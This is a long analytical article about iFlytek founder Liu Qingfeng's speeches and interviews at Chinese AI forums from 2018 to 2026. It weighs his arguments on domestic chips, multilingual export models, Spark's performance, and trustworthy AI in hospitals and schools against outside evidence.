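# Liu Qingfeng's speeches at the World AI Conference and other official AI forums in China

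## Who Liu Qingfeng is and where he speaks

Liu Qingfeng is the founder and chairman of iFlytek, a speech-recognition and AI company in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province in eastern China. He is also a deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature. Liu has spoken at several of the large AI conferences that Chinese ministries and city governments hold every year. At these conferences, at iFlytek's own launches and in interviews, he has argued that China should train its AI models on Chinese chips, that other countries need a "second choice" besides American AI, and that AI has to be trustworthy before people will use it widely.

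Liu described his career to students at Tsinghua and Peking Universities during a recruiting tour in September 2026, which 张 (2026) covered for Shenzhen News in *刘庆峰对话清北学子*. As an undergraduate at the University of Science and Technology of China, he worked on a speech-synthesis system that won a 1995 contest under the 863 Programme, a state fund for high technology. In his first year of graduate school, he led a group of more than twenty people and dropped a plan to study abroad because leaving would have interrupted the work. He started iFlytek in 1999, while still a doctoral student. By his own account, he expected a profit within two or three years, but the company lost money for five. Business picked up in 2004, and the company listed on the Shenzhen exchange in 2008.

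His seat in the legislature is easiest to document for recent terms. *IFLYTEK Chairman Proposes to Optimize Educational and Medical Services with AI* (Zhang, 2022) identified him as a deputy to the 13th NPC, which sat from 2018 to 2023. He evidently sits in the 14th as well, since in October 2026 he told the business newspaper National Business Daily about the "No. 1 proposal" he had made at that year's session (李, 2026, *暂不必担忧模型的失控，更迫切的问题就在眼前*).

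### iFlytek and the state

iFlytek trades publicly, but its largest shareholder is China Mobile, the state telecoms operator, and the city of Hefei is an investor too. Much of its business is in schools and clinics, which in China are mostly public. In iFLYTEK's *From Chatbots to Real-World Impact* (2026), the company counted more than 60,000 schools using its education products and over 330,000 doctors using its diagnostic assistant. The same assistant works in more than 800 counties and districts, according to a statement by Liu in 人民日报's *科大讯飞刘庆峰：在自主可控的技术底座上持续创新，推动安全可信AI应用* (2026), which appeared in the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily. When Liu urges officials to bring AI into classrooms and rural clinics, then, he is partly talking to his own customers.

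One of those markets is Xinjiang. The university newspaper 中国科大报 (2022) reported that 266 schools and kindergartens in Pishan, a county in southern Xinjiang, were routinely using an iFlytek teaching system built around Mandarin and Chinese national identity. Anhui's aid office for Xinjiang had backed the project, which Liu cited in a proposal to the legislature.

In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that Chinese authorities had collected tens of thousands of voice samples for use with iFlytek's voice-identification technology. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put iFlytek on its Entity List, alleging that the company had a part in surveillance and rights abuses in Xinjiang. American firms need a licence to sell US technology, including advanced chips, to a company on that list. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended a research partnership with iFlytek in 2020.

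iFlytek presents 2019 as the year it learned not to depend on foreign suppliers. 环球网's case study *AI让机器越来越“会说”* describes a "chokepoint" in speech technology that year, after which iFlytek built its own systems for the world's main official languages within two years. It was later the official supplier of automatic translation at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. So when Liu talks about "self-reliant and controllable" technology, the Chinese policy phrase for technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off, he has direct experience of the problem and an obvious commercial interest in the state paying to solve it.

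### The forums and their hosts

The World AI Conference (WAIC) has met in Shanghai every year since 2018. *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter*, a notice from Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (SHEITC), lists the first conference's sponsors as the city government, the national planning commission, the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and the two national academies of science and engineering. The list varies, and for 2021 the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) named the science ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the city.

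Officials, executives, academics and the public attend the conference. For 2021, the organisers reported 1,261 speakers, 108 sessions, about 140,000 visitors and 324 exhibitors (世界人工智能大会, 2021). They also counted 155 signed projects, which suggests that making deals is an important purpose of the event.

A company chairman speaks at WAIC partly to present a view of AI and partly to maintain relations with the host city. The fullest record of the 2018 speeches is a digest by CDA数据分析师, a Chinese data analysts' organisation, titled *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享* (2018). Jack Ma of Alibaba, Pony Ma of Tencent and Lei Jun of Xiaomi all began by greeting Li Qiang, then Shanghai's Party secretary and later China's premier. Pony Ma praised the city's AI plans and said Tencent had just settled its east China headquarters there. An Amazon vice-president announced a research institute in Shanghai. The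 local broadcaster Kankanews later counted eight corporate AI centres, eight platforms, three research institutes and a ten-billion-yuan fund that came to the city with that first conference.

Liu's summary in the digest contains no such pledge, but on 27 September 2018, ten days after the conference opened, Shanghai signed a strategic partnership with his company, iFlytek, and Li Qiang and the mayor met Liu (SHEITC, *The Shanghai Municipal Government and iFlytek signed a framework agreement*, 2018). That record doesn't show that the speech led to the deal. Framework agreements take time to draft, so the speech and the signing were probably both part of the same effort to build a partnership.

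Companies also use the stage to show their products. Pony Ma told the audience that the screen on his left carried Tencent's machine translation and the one on his right iFlytek's. Audiences can find such displays hard to judge. Dai (2018) reported in *National AI champion iFlytek in dispute over ‘automated’ speech translation* that, in the same month, an interpreter at a different Shanghai forum accused iFlytek of passing off his work as the output of its AI, which the company denied.

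The World Voice Expo in Hefei differs in that its main exhibitor, iFlytek, also runs it. Chinese conferences commonly have separate bodies to guide, host and organise them. According to a company notice carried by 格隆匯's *科大訊飛(002230.SZ):公司承辦的第六屆世界聲博會暨2023科大訊飛全球1024開發者節* (2023), the industry ministry and Anhui province guided the October 2023 event, the province's economy and information department and the city of Hefei hosted it, and iFlytek organised it.

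The programme was largely iFlytek's as well. The Expo shares its dates and venue with the 1024 Developer Festival, the company's annual event around 24 October. The two events merged in 2018, according to Xinhua's *Developers promote innovation at AI and speech-technology expo* (2021). At the 2023 opening forum, iFlytek planned to launch version 3.0 of Spark, its family of large language models, which it advertised as better than ChatGPT in Chinese and equal to it in English. Xinhua and the Party's study app were among the outlets that streamed the forum. Viewers that morning would have seen a product launch backed by a ministry, a province and a city. Hefei was both host and investor. The joint format continued in 2024, when both events opened in Hefei on 24 October, according to Xinhua's *7th World Voice Expo kicks off in Hefei, E China* (2024).

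In October 2026 the festival's main forum was at the China National Convention Center in Beijing, with a parallel exhibition in Hefei. *科大讯飞1024开发者节北京科博展启幕在即* (赵, 2026), a preview in China Science Daily, named no ministry, province or city as host. On that evidence, the festival was a company event, and Liu spoke there for the company on 22 October.

IT之家's *科大讯飞1024开发者节猛攒大招* (2026) reports that Liu asked the audience three questions: how to make large models both safe and cheap, how to move AI into the physical world, and how to get from helping individuals to helping whole organisations. 每日经济新闻's *科大讯飞，要从“端侧”突围* (2026) summarises his main answer to all three as a small model that runs on the user's own device. iFlytek released such a model that day.

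The third forum is the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin, which the city government hosts with national ministries and academies. In 2024 it was called the World Intelligence Expo. iFlytek demonstrated its technology there early on. On 16 May 2018 the audience heard Donald Trump praise advances in AI by video link from Washington, in nearly perfect Chinese synthesized by iFlytek, according to a China Daily profile of Liu (Ma, 2018).

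### The speeches of 2018 and 2019

Liu's best-known early message is that people and machines should work together, which he calls "human-machine coupling." He made the remark at WAIC in Shanghai, although Zhang (2018), in the China Daily picture gallery *Business leaders have their say on AI*, printed it under a photograph of Liu at the Tianjin congress in May. The gallery's first page, reposted as China Daily's *Business leaders have their say on AI* (2018), introduces the quotations as coming from WAIC, and the digest of the Shanghai speeches has the same three points in the same order.

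Liu's Shanghai speech was titled "AI will be a great historical process". He said the next stage of AI depended on better algorithms, a link between brain science and mathematical modelling, and human-machine coupling to raise efficiency. The two accounts differ on algorithms. In the Chinese digest, he asks whether AI could learn by itself without large amounts of training data, and so grow from industry-specific tools into general AI. In the English gallery, he says data training will push machines toward learning by themselves. The Chinese version is probably closer to what he said, since he normally speaks in Chinese and that version makes better sense as a call for an algorithmic breakthrough.

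He also forecast that speech-to-speech machine translation would reach "professional grade eight" the following year, a reference to the top examination for English majors at Chinese universities. He sounded more careful two months later, at Shanghai International Studies University on 9 November 2018. The university reported that he described coupling as machines assisting people and people supporting machines, and said that much remained to be done before it worked in interpreting. Coupling is a sensible description of what translation software could do in 2018, but it also suits a company that sells to teachers, doctors and interpreters and would rather not tell them that it means to replace them.

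In Tianjin on 16 May 2019, Liu said that AI had entered "the year of large-scale application", according to China Daily's *Quotable quotes from business leaders at 3rd WIC* (2019). As evidence, he cited products that iFlytek had developed from small samples of data and a machine that had beaten people at English reading comprehension. Neither shows large-scale application, because the first is about how a company makes its products and the second is a test result.

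China Daily's *IFlytek chief urges AI innovation* (2019) reports that Liu had already used the line two months earlier in Beijing, during the annual session of the legislature. He added there that overseas companies had almost monopolised the speech market twenty years before, and that "we" had since taken back 70 percent of the main market for Chinese speech. At that point he was treating foreign competition as a matter of market share, as iFlytek was not put on the US Entity List until October.

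### Which speeches can be confirmed

2018 is the only year for which a WAIC speech by Liu himself can be confirmed. He may also have spoken between 2019 and 2024, but this is unconfirmed. iFlytek was very visible at the conference in 2025 and 2026, but its own reports mention no speech by its chairman in either year. iFLYTEK (2025) describes the company as WAIC's translation partner, whose software interpreted the opening keynote by the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In 2026, by the company's account, it was also a "strategic partner". The speaker at iFlytek's own symposium during WAIC 2025 was a colleague, Liu Cong, whose remarks should not be credited to the chairman.

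Liu's appearances elsewhere are better documented, particularly those in the autumn of 2026. He also gave a video interview at the festival that autumn, which the state news agency published on its website, 新华网, as *刘庆峰：人工智能是一场需要凝心聚力的长跑* (2026).

| Date and place | Occasion | Theme | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018, Shanghai | WAIC (state-hosted forum) | Human-machine coupling; the next steps for AI | Third-party summary, CDA数据分析师 |
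| 9 November 2018, Shanghai | University dialogue | Coupling in interpreting | University report, SISU |
| March 2019, Beijing | Remarks during the NPC session | AI's value realised in 2019 | Press report, China Daily |
| 16 May 2019, Tianjin | World Intelligence Congress (state-hosted forum) | Year of large-scale application | Press report, China Daily |
| 25 October 2021, Hefei | World Voice Expo (state-hosted, run by iFlytek) | Growth of iFlytek's developer platform | Press quotation, Xinhua |
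| 6 May 2023, Hefei | Company launch | First Spark model | Press report |
| June 2024, Beijing | Company launch | Spark 4.0; training on domestic computing | Press report |
| September 2026, Beijing | Company recruiting talks | Careers in the age of AI | Edited questions and answers, 张 |
| 22 October 2026, Beijing | 1024 Developer Festival (company event) | Models that run on devices | Press summary, 每日经济新闻 |
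| 22 October 2026, Beijing | Newspaper interview | Jobs, social security and loss of control | Press interview, 李 |
| October 2026, Beijing | Video interview at the festival | Self-reliance; uses of large models | State media interview, 新华网 |
| 2 November 2026 | Newspaper statement | Trustworthy AI | Published text, 人民日报 |

Liu also spoke at the Tianjin forum in 2023 and 2024, by which time iFlytek had a large language model to promote. The published accounts of his 2018 and 2019 forum speeches are only a few sentences each, so they record his slogans but little of his reasoning. The interviews are more useful for understanding his reasoning because a reporter could ask him what he meant.

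## Domestic computing, industrial policy and foreign competition

On 18 May 2023, at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin, Liu said that to seize its chance in AI, China had to build platforms that it controlled itself and learn from the most advanced technology elsewhere. iFlytek had released the first version of Spark twelve days earlier. According to China Daily's *iFlytek chairman* (2023), Liu claimed that Spark already beat ChatGPT at writing text, answering knowledge questions and doing mathematics. He forecast that it would match ChatGPT overall in October and surpass the version then available in Chinese.

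At that point, "self-reliant and controllable" could have meant little more than that a Chinese company owned the model, but Liu used the phrase much more narrowly over the next three years. At the World Voice Expo in Hefei in October 2023, he launched Spark 3.0, and iFlytek and Huawei announced Feixing-1, a cluster of about 10,000 Huawei Ascend chips for training large models. At the same event a year later, he launched Spark 4.0 Turbo, and iFlytek started work on a larger cluster, Feixing-2.

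Between those launches, in June 2024, he gave a keynote at the opening of the Tianjin expo. According to iFlytek's *Embracing the Future of Autonomous and Controllable Large Models* (2024), he argued that China needed base models under its own control because a strong general model would let it excel in specialised fields. He also said that Tianjin had almost 100,000 of iFlytek's developer teams. The city was also a customer, with the company's health products already in 11 of its districts and 162 of its health centres.

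By October 2026, Chinese chips had become central to Liu's argument. At iFlytek's festival in Beijing on 22 October, he presented Spark-X2.6 as proof that a Chinese company could train a model for long, complicated tasks on Chinese hardware.

### The four layers of control

In interviews after that speech, Liu divided full control into four layers. The base layer is computing, where he wants Chinese developers to use domestic chips to train models as well as to run them. He said they also need to master the algorithms and be able to keep improving them. They should collect and clean their own data rather than rely only on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Finally, they need to design hardware and software together for particular industries. The list appeared in Blue Whale News (2026), *科大讯飞刘庆峰：国产算力的差距有望在未来两年拉平*, and in National Business Daily.

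Liu emphasizes training most, and his argument is good. Suppose a company trains its model on Nvidia chips and then runs it on Huawei's. It can say that it uses domestic computing, and its customers will notice no difference. If the United States then cuts off the supply of chips, the existing model keeps working, but the company can't build the next one. The risk is real for iFlytek, which has been under US restrictions since 2019. Distillation creates a similar dependence, since a developer that trains its model on a foreign model's answers needs continued access to that model.

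Liu's second argument is about shared tools. Training software depends on libraries of operators, the small programs that carry out basic calculations efficiently on a given chip. Nvidia's users can draw on years of such work. Liu told Blue Whale News that most Chinese developers use domestic chips only to run finished models, so there is very little training software for them to share. When a company avoids training on these chips, it remains just as hard for the next company to do so. Liu said he didn't want iFlytek to be the only company training on Chinese chips.

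A few other groups have also used Chinese chips to train large models. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on its Ascend chips in 2025. A team led by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute has since used Ascend chips for the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of data, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026).

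The main technical obstacle is memory. A model that works on a whole code base, or carries out a task in many steps, has to process a very long text at once. Chinese chips have less memory bandwidth than Nvidia's, so they move data in and out of memory more slowly. Liu said such tasks used to be too big to fit and too slow to train. Jiemian (2026) reports in *要“用得起”也要“用得好”，科大讯飞为行业重算AI“成本账”*, an admiring article, that iFlytek's software separates long tasks from short ones during training and schedules them differently across the chips, which made training on very long texts four times as efficient.

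Liu said iFlytek used to need a year to train a major version that took other companies three months, and that its training was now four times faster. A fourfold gain across the whole training run would bring iFlytek level with its rivals, but Jiemian ties the gain to very long texts. If other parts of the run sped up less, iFlytek would still need more than three months.

Spark-X2.6 was also less new than its launch suggested. Six weeks earlier, on 7 September, iFlytek had released Spark-X2.5, as reported in 每日经济新闻's *讯飞星火X2.5正式发布，基于全国产算力完成全流程训练及推理* (2026). X2.5 had the same design and size, with 293 billion parameters, of which about 30 billion are active at any moment. The company said that it had trained X2.5 wholly on domestic computing too, with an emphasis on code and multi-step tasks. Liu said that X2.6 came from two or three rounds of training, so it is probably a further-trained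 X2.5. That is a normal way to improve a model, but it means the October launch doesn't show how long iFlytek would need to train a new one from scratch.

Two things seem inconsistent with the four layers. The first is Liu's remark that month, in China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026), that one reason for foreign customers to choose iFlytek is that its system can train on both Nvidia's and Chinese platforms. This need not be a contradiction, since a foreign buyer may already own Nvidia chips. But it suggests that he treats training on Chinese chips alone as a requirement for China and an option for everyone else.

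The other is chip manufacturing, which his list leaves out. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, but the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has to make them, and US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Chinese replacements for those machines only after 2030. A model trained entirely on Ascend chips therefore still depends on which chipmaking equipment foreign governments allow China to buy.

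### The "second choice"

Liu's foreign-policy argument follows from his domestic one. He told National Business Daily that only a model trained on Chinese computing can really be exported to the world, because nobody can then cut it off. iFlytek's "second choice" offer is based on this argument.

The clearest use of the phrase was at WAIC in Shanghai on 28 July 2025, when Liu's colleague Liu Cong, the head of iFlytek's research institute, spoke at the company's symposium to about 30 experts from nearly 20 countries. According to *iFlytek holds international LLM symposium* (Ma, 2025), he presented a version of Spark that supports more than 130 languages and said that it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in several, including Arabic, German and Japanese.

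The guests described a real need for models that work well in their own languages. Vlado Delić of the University of Novi Sad in Serbia said that Serbian makes up less than 0.1 percent of the text in general-purpose models, which matters when people use them for medicine or law. He and iFlytek planned to have a regional model ready for the 2027 Belgrade Expo. According to a report iFlytek published that August, another speaker, Avner Algom, said that his Israeli association had built a Hebrew-English model from open-source software. Countries therefore have a third, cheaper option, which is to adapt a free model without depending on an American or Chinese supplier.

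Liu made a more political case in October 2026. He told Blue Whale News that iFlytek's multilingual model represents China in fields that matter to other countries' welfare and strategy, and that it affects China's future influence. He contrasted it with an open-source model that anyone can use, but Global Times reports that iFlytek open-sourced Spark-X2.6 the day before the interview appeared. A foreign government might also hesitate to let its health or school system add to another country's strategic influence.

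Liu gave China Daily his own figures as evidence that the offer is working. He said iFlytek has 600,000 overseas developers in more than 220 countries and regions. He also said it has AI cooperation with more than half of the 29 countries that signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organization at WAIC a year earlier.

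Those numbers show a wide reach but give little indication of its depth. The company had claimed more than 10 million developers worldwide by 2025, so overseas developers are at most about 6 percent of the total. "AI cooperation" with at least 15 countries could cover anything from a national contract to a university research project, and Liu didn't name the countries. Signing the agreement is also a diplomatic act, and a country can join an organisation that China sponsors while still using American models.

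In the same interview, Liu acknowledged that the United States still leads in computing infrastructure and in pushing models to their limits, and that open-source Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen have considerable influence abroad. iFlytek therefore has to compete with other Chinese companies to be the second choice, and some of them give their models away.

### Can Chinese chips draw level in two years?

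Liu said in October 2026 that domestic computing was nearly two generations behind the world's best and would draw level within two years. As an example of the gap, he told National Business Daily that developers can check an approach to a complex mathematical task in a month on Nvidia chips, while half a year on Chinese chips may get them only 80 percent of the way.

The best reason to take the forecast seriously is that part of the delay comes from missing software, which can improve quickly. iFlytek's fourfold gain on long texts came from better use of existing chips, and shared tools could bring similar gains to other companies.

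The hardware evidence points strongly the other way. Somala and Bye compared Huawei with Nvidia in 2026 on two measures, the performance of each chip and the number of chips made:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Main AI chip in 2026 | Ascend 950 | B300 |
| Performance per chip | About one-seventh of a B300 | About seven times an Ascend 950 |
| Estimated production in 2026 | 1.5 million | About 6 million |
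| Total computing produced | About 1/25 of Nvidia's | About 25 times Huawei's |

They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind on both performance and total production until 2030. Huawei has an ambitious plan to raise performance sevenfold over two generations of Ascend chips, but even if it succeeds, an Ascend chip would only roughly match Nvidia's current B300. Nvidia will have newer chips by then. It reportedly plans to start stacking layers of circuits in 2028, two years before Huawei's Ascend line does.

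For another Epoch AI study, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined satellite images of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

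Horinger is probably among the largest AI data centres in China, and it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye project that Horinger will remain far behind until at least 2028, when Liu's two years end. This comparison covers only one site in each country, and the estimate for Horinger could be off by half, but neither limitation comes close to explaining a fourteenfold gap.

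Liu's side got some good news in December, when DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for paying users on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). With inputs averaging 98,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek reported that each chip brought in 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, according to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026).

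But this is inference, which Liu says doesn't settle the matter. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the government-affiliated CCID institute, explained in 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) that inference uses a finished model, whose parameters are fairly fixed, so engineers can tune the software closely to one kind of chip. Zhong added that companies can use Chinese chips for important services even if the chips don't individually match foreign ones. Moving those services to domestic chips could also free some high-end computing for developing the next generation of models.

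If that high-end computing is foreign, Zhong's plan is close to the arrangement Liu warns against, in which Nvidia chips train the models and Chinese chips run them for users. The plan is also a sensible way for a company to use scarce hardware. DeepSeek's success could therefore make Chinese chips more useful while weakening the commercial reason to do the harder work of training models on them.

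Liu's strategy allows for a shortage of computing. iFlytek doesn't plan to make its cloud model very large, and it puts much of its effort into small on-device models. He said domestic chips are already good enough to train these small models, so iFlytek can compete with anyone on them. He expects about 60 percent of uses to run on the device eventually, 30 percent to be shared between device and cloud, and 10 percent to need the cloud alone. At the launch he said the small Spark model can complete 41.9 percent of multi-step tasks, compared with 12.8 percent for typical models of its kind. Relying on small models seems a more realistic answer to the chip gap than the two-year forecast, and is certainly more realistic than his hope that quantum computing could multiply the available computing thousands of times within three to five years.

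### How good is Spark?

Liu made a similar forecast earlier in Tianjin, that Spark would match ChatGPT by October 2023, and its accuracy is hard to verify. iFlytek declared success on schedule, citing "reputable evaluations" that had ranked Spark 3.0 highly, but did not name them (iFLYTEK, 2023). The target was also modest. OpenAI had offered GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users since March 2023, but iFlytek planned to match GPT-4 only in the first half of 2024, so "ChatGPT" in the forecast probably meant the older, free version. Spark 3.0 may well have reached that level in Chinese, but the evidence is mostly the company's own word.

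iFlytek says only that Spark-X2.6 is comparable to leading systems on several technical benchmarks, and independent results are scarce. SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation that tests language models, published a ranking in early November 2026, two weeks after the launch. Google's Gemini 4 came first with 73.62 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 61.46, according to TechWeb's *最新中文大模型排名出炉！Kimi拿下国内第一，Gemini登顶总榜* (2026). Two weeks later, new models from Alibaba and Tencent tied with Kimi, according to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026). Neither report listed Spark among the leaders, and SuperCLUE may not have tested it.

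The nearest outside result is for an earlier model, Spark X2. In June 2026 the education institute of the Yangcheng Evening News, a Guangzhou newspaper, gave eight models the provincial university entrance examination. Spark X2 scored more than 700 out of 750 in both the science and humanities tracks, according to 中金在线's *8款大模型同场高考，讯飞星火物理类、历史类双线站上700分* (2026). That is a strong result on school examinations, one of iFlytek's specialities, but it is little evidence of ability to write software or carry out long tasks, which Liu advertised in October.

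If the best Chinese models trail Gemini by twelve points, iFlytek shares the gap Liu wants to close with other Chinese developers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. Both support Liu's case that China needs its own chips and data, but they don't show that Spark is the model to back.

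### Industrial policy and iFlytek's interest

Liu's advice to the government closely matches the needs of his company, iFlytek. A rule that only models trained on Chinese chips count as self-reliant would favour iFlytek over rivals that train on Nvidia chips. If more companies trained on domestic chips, the cost of tools that iFlytek now has to build itself would be spread among them. Liu has also asked the legislature for national plans and funding for domestic computing.

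When Blue Whale News asked about the financial risk of this spending, Liu said that somebody still had to push models to their limits. He said China should use its "whole-nation system", in which the state concentrates resources on a national goal, to avoid duplicated projects that waste billions of yuan. In the same interview he called iFlytek part of the "national team" in AI, so a policy of fewer, better-funded projects would presumably include the company.

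None of this makes the advice wrong. iFlytek would have reason to want domestic chips even if the state didn't pay for them. But Liu wants many companies to train on Chinese chips and also wants the state to prevent wasteful duplication. These goals are compatible only if companies share their tools while the state limits how many large models it supports, and he hasn't said who would choose the models.

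Liu answers doubts about Spark's quality by citing its large-scale deployment as proof. At the October launch, he said the model performed better in state-owned companies, schools, hospitals and courts than its benchmark scores suggested. By his count, iFlytek built about 70 percent of China's smart-education demonstration zones and supplies more than 80 percent of the AI models in the country's energy sector. He told China Daily that foreign partners are persuaded when they see these systems working.

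Deployment is useful evidence because schools and clinics will find faults that benchmarks miss. But most of these customers are public bodies or state-owned companies in a country whose policy favours self-reliant technology. Their purchases show that iFlytek can deliver large projects, but not that Spark would beat an American model in open competition. Purchases by foreign buyers who are free to choose either would be better evidence. The overseas examples in China Daily's article are translation screens at two Bangkok shopping destinations and a talking digital guide at the city's Don Mueang airport. Both use speech and translation technology, which iFlytek was good at long before it had a large language model.

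## Trustworthy AI and the risk of losing control

Liu points to Spark's use in schools, hospitals and courts as evidence that it works. A wrong answer in any of these places can do serious harm. In the statement People's Daily carried on 2 November 2026, he set out what companies must do to make AI safe and trustworthy.

Liu said that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. A person can read a bad answer and ignore it, but a system with access to a hospital's records can do damage before anyone checks it. He wants companies to decide, while they design a product, which data the system may use, which actions a person has to confirm, which judgements a professional has to review, and how people will trace the cause when something goes wrong.

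None of these rules makes the model itself more accurate, which was Liu's concern three years earlier. At the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin on 18 May 2023, he acknowledged that "pure" large models struggle to keep their knowledge up to date and can get factual questions wrong, as Ma (2023) reported in *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC*. A model learns from text written before a certain date, so it lacks information about later events unless its developer retrains it or connects it to a source such as a search engine. It also produces fluent text whether or not the facts support it. Liu still promoted his own product in the same speech, saying that Spark beat ChatGPT at knowledge questions.

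iFlytek soon suffered from this weakness itself. Six days later its shares fell 4.26 percent after a screenshot spread of an article, apparently the work of a chatbot, that made unsubstantiated claims about iFlytek violating users' privacy, according to Caixin's *Iflytek Stock Plunges After Chatbot Cries Foul* (2023).

Liu's later emphasis on procedure is sensible, because a developer can promise that a system will ask for approval before changing a patient's record, but not that a model will never state a falsehood. The idea isn't particularly his. At WAIC in July 2026, Su Hao of Fudan University said that reliability, clear limits and traceable errors were all crucial, according to Xinhua. A few days later, on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, Zhong Yan similarly called for fixed permissions, limits and tracing for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks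 with software tools.

iFlytek has had trouble with the rule on data. In 2021 the major app stores removed its input app, which people use to type and dictate, because the app didn't meet the requirements for user consent to its cloud features, according to the OECD's *iFlytek AI Input Method App Removed for Privacy Violations, Causing Stock Crash* (2021). The company fixed the problem and disciplined staff. But a rule that a company writes and enforces itself protects users only while the company keeps it.

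Jinghua Misuan, a start-up that exhibited at WAIC in 2026, offered a different approach. Its founder, Lin Xiuchun, told People's Daily Online that its software encrypts files on the user's device and the model works on the encrypted text, so neither hackers nor the company can read it. An insurer pays users if their data leak anyway. This approach would reduce the need to trust the company with data, but it would not prevent false answers.

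### The medical assistant

Liu's main example is iFlytek's assistant for doctors in local clinics. It suggests diagnoses and warns of risks, and the doctor makes the final judgement. Under his rules, the clinic would first decide which parts of a patient's record the assistant may read. A person would confirm any change to that record, and the doctor would review each diagnosis. If the patient got worse, someone would need to find out what the assistant had suggested and why, and what the doctor did next. Liu described the doctor's role but not how the assistant handles the other steps.

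Leaving the decision to the doctor helps because the doctor can examine the patient and may know things that nobody typed into the system. But it protects the patient only if the doctor notices the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant gets two diagnoses in a hundred wrong, a specialist might catch both, while a village doctor who relies on it because there is no specialist nearby may catch neither, especially after months of good suggestions. The assistant is probably most useful where doctors have the least expertise, but those doctors are also the least able to check its work.

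The arrangement also makes the doctor responsible for the diagnosis, which suits iFlytek. To show that the review works, the company could publish how often doctors reject the assistant's suggestions and how often the doctors turn out to be right. If doctors almost never disagree with the assistant, their final say doesn't mean much. Liu cited the number of counties and districts that use the assistant, which doesn't show whether the review works.

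### Trust and domestic technology

In the same statement, Liu said that trustworthy AI needs a self-reliant and controllable base. He argued that chips, software frameworks, models and applications must work together for developers to train models, run them reliably and improve them quickly. His four layers of full control rest on the same reasoning, which is mostly about supply.

An article in Economic Daily on 30 October 2026 similarly argued that China's AI industry can't be secure while others control its advanced chips and basic frameworks. It added that China can't stay ahead in models by working in isolation, because so much of AI is open source.

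Liu could make a better argument by pointing out that a developer that trained its own model on its own data can try to trace a mistake to that data and retrain the model. A developer that rents a foreign model over the internet can't do this, and may not know when the owner changes it. Running the model locally can also keep patients' records inside the hospital.

But these benefits come from control over the model and the data, and have very little to do with who made the chips. A language model hallucinates because of what it learned and how its developers trained it. Ascend and Nvidia chips perform the same kinds of calculation, so a model trained entirely on Chinese hardware can still invent a drug interaction. Liu evidently knows this, since he made a proposal about hallucination to the legislature in 2025. If training on Chinese chips takes longer, as he says, some corrections may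 even arrive later.

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that the Chinese term for "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Liu can therefore use the same word for a secure supply of chips and a safe medical system. This makes the two seem more closely connected than they are, although a hospital would need separate evidence for each.

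### The study tablet and Mao

On 24 October 2023, the day Liu launched Spark 3.0 in Hefei, iFlytek's shares hit the exchange's daily loss limit and closed down 9.97 percent at 46.70 yuan, according to 財華香港網 (2023), a Hong Kong financial news site. Users of Baidu's publishing platform Baijiahao had shared photos of a customer complaining about a child's iFlytek study tablet. The tablet had reportedly described Mao Zedong as "narrow-minded" and "intolerant" for starting the Cultural Revolution.

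Reuters couldn't verify the customer's account, according to *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao*. iFlytek didn't respond to the agency's request for comment, but a customer service representative said the company had dealt with the incident.

Liu's reply, made through Chinese media, confirms that there was a problem with the content. The news outlet Cailianshe quoted him as saying that a supplier had provided the material on trial, and that both the supplier and iFlytek staff had been disciplined. According to 財華香港網, the text was an essay called "Lin Xiangru", after a statesman of ancient China. Liu said that iFlytek had taken the essay down as soon as the company found it and had extended the content review for its large model to the tablet.

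Social media users accused the tablet of generating the essay. If Liu was right, though, the essay could have been an ordinary text in the tablet's library, and the incident may not have been a failure of generative AI. His remedy of extending the model's review to the tablet fits that explanation, because the company would have had less reason to do this if the model had produced the essay. The published accounts don't establish whether a person or a machine wrote it.

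Investors also had another reason to sell, because iFlytek had just reported an 82 percent fall in quarterly profit. Its shares dropped 5.1 percent to 51.08 yuan on 20 October, as Shi (2023) reported in *IFlytek's Shares Drop After AI Firm's Third-Quarter Profit Sinks*. But the closing figures for 24 October imply a price of about 51.87 yuan the day before, so the shares had steadied after the results. The reports about Mao therefore probably triggered the fall on 24 October. TechNode gives the same explanation in *iFlytek claims its enhanced LLM is on par with GPT-3.5* (2023).

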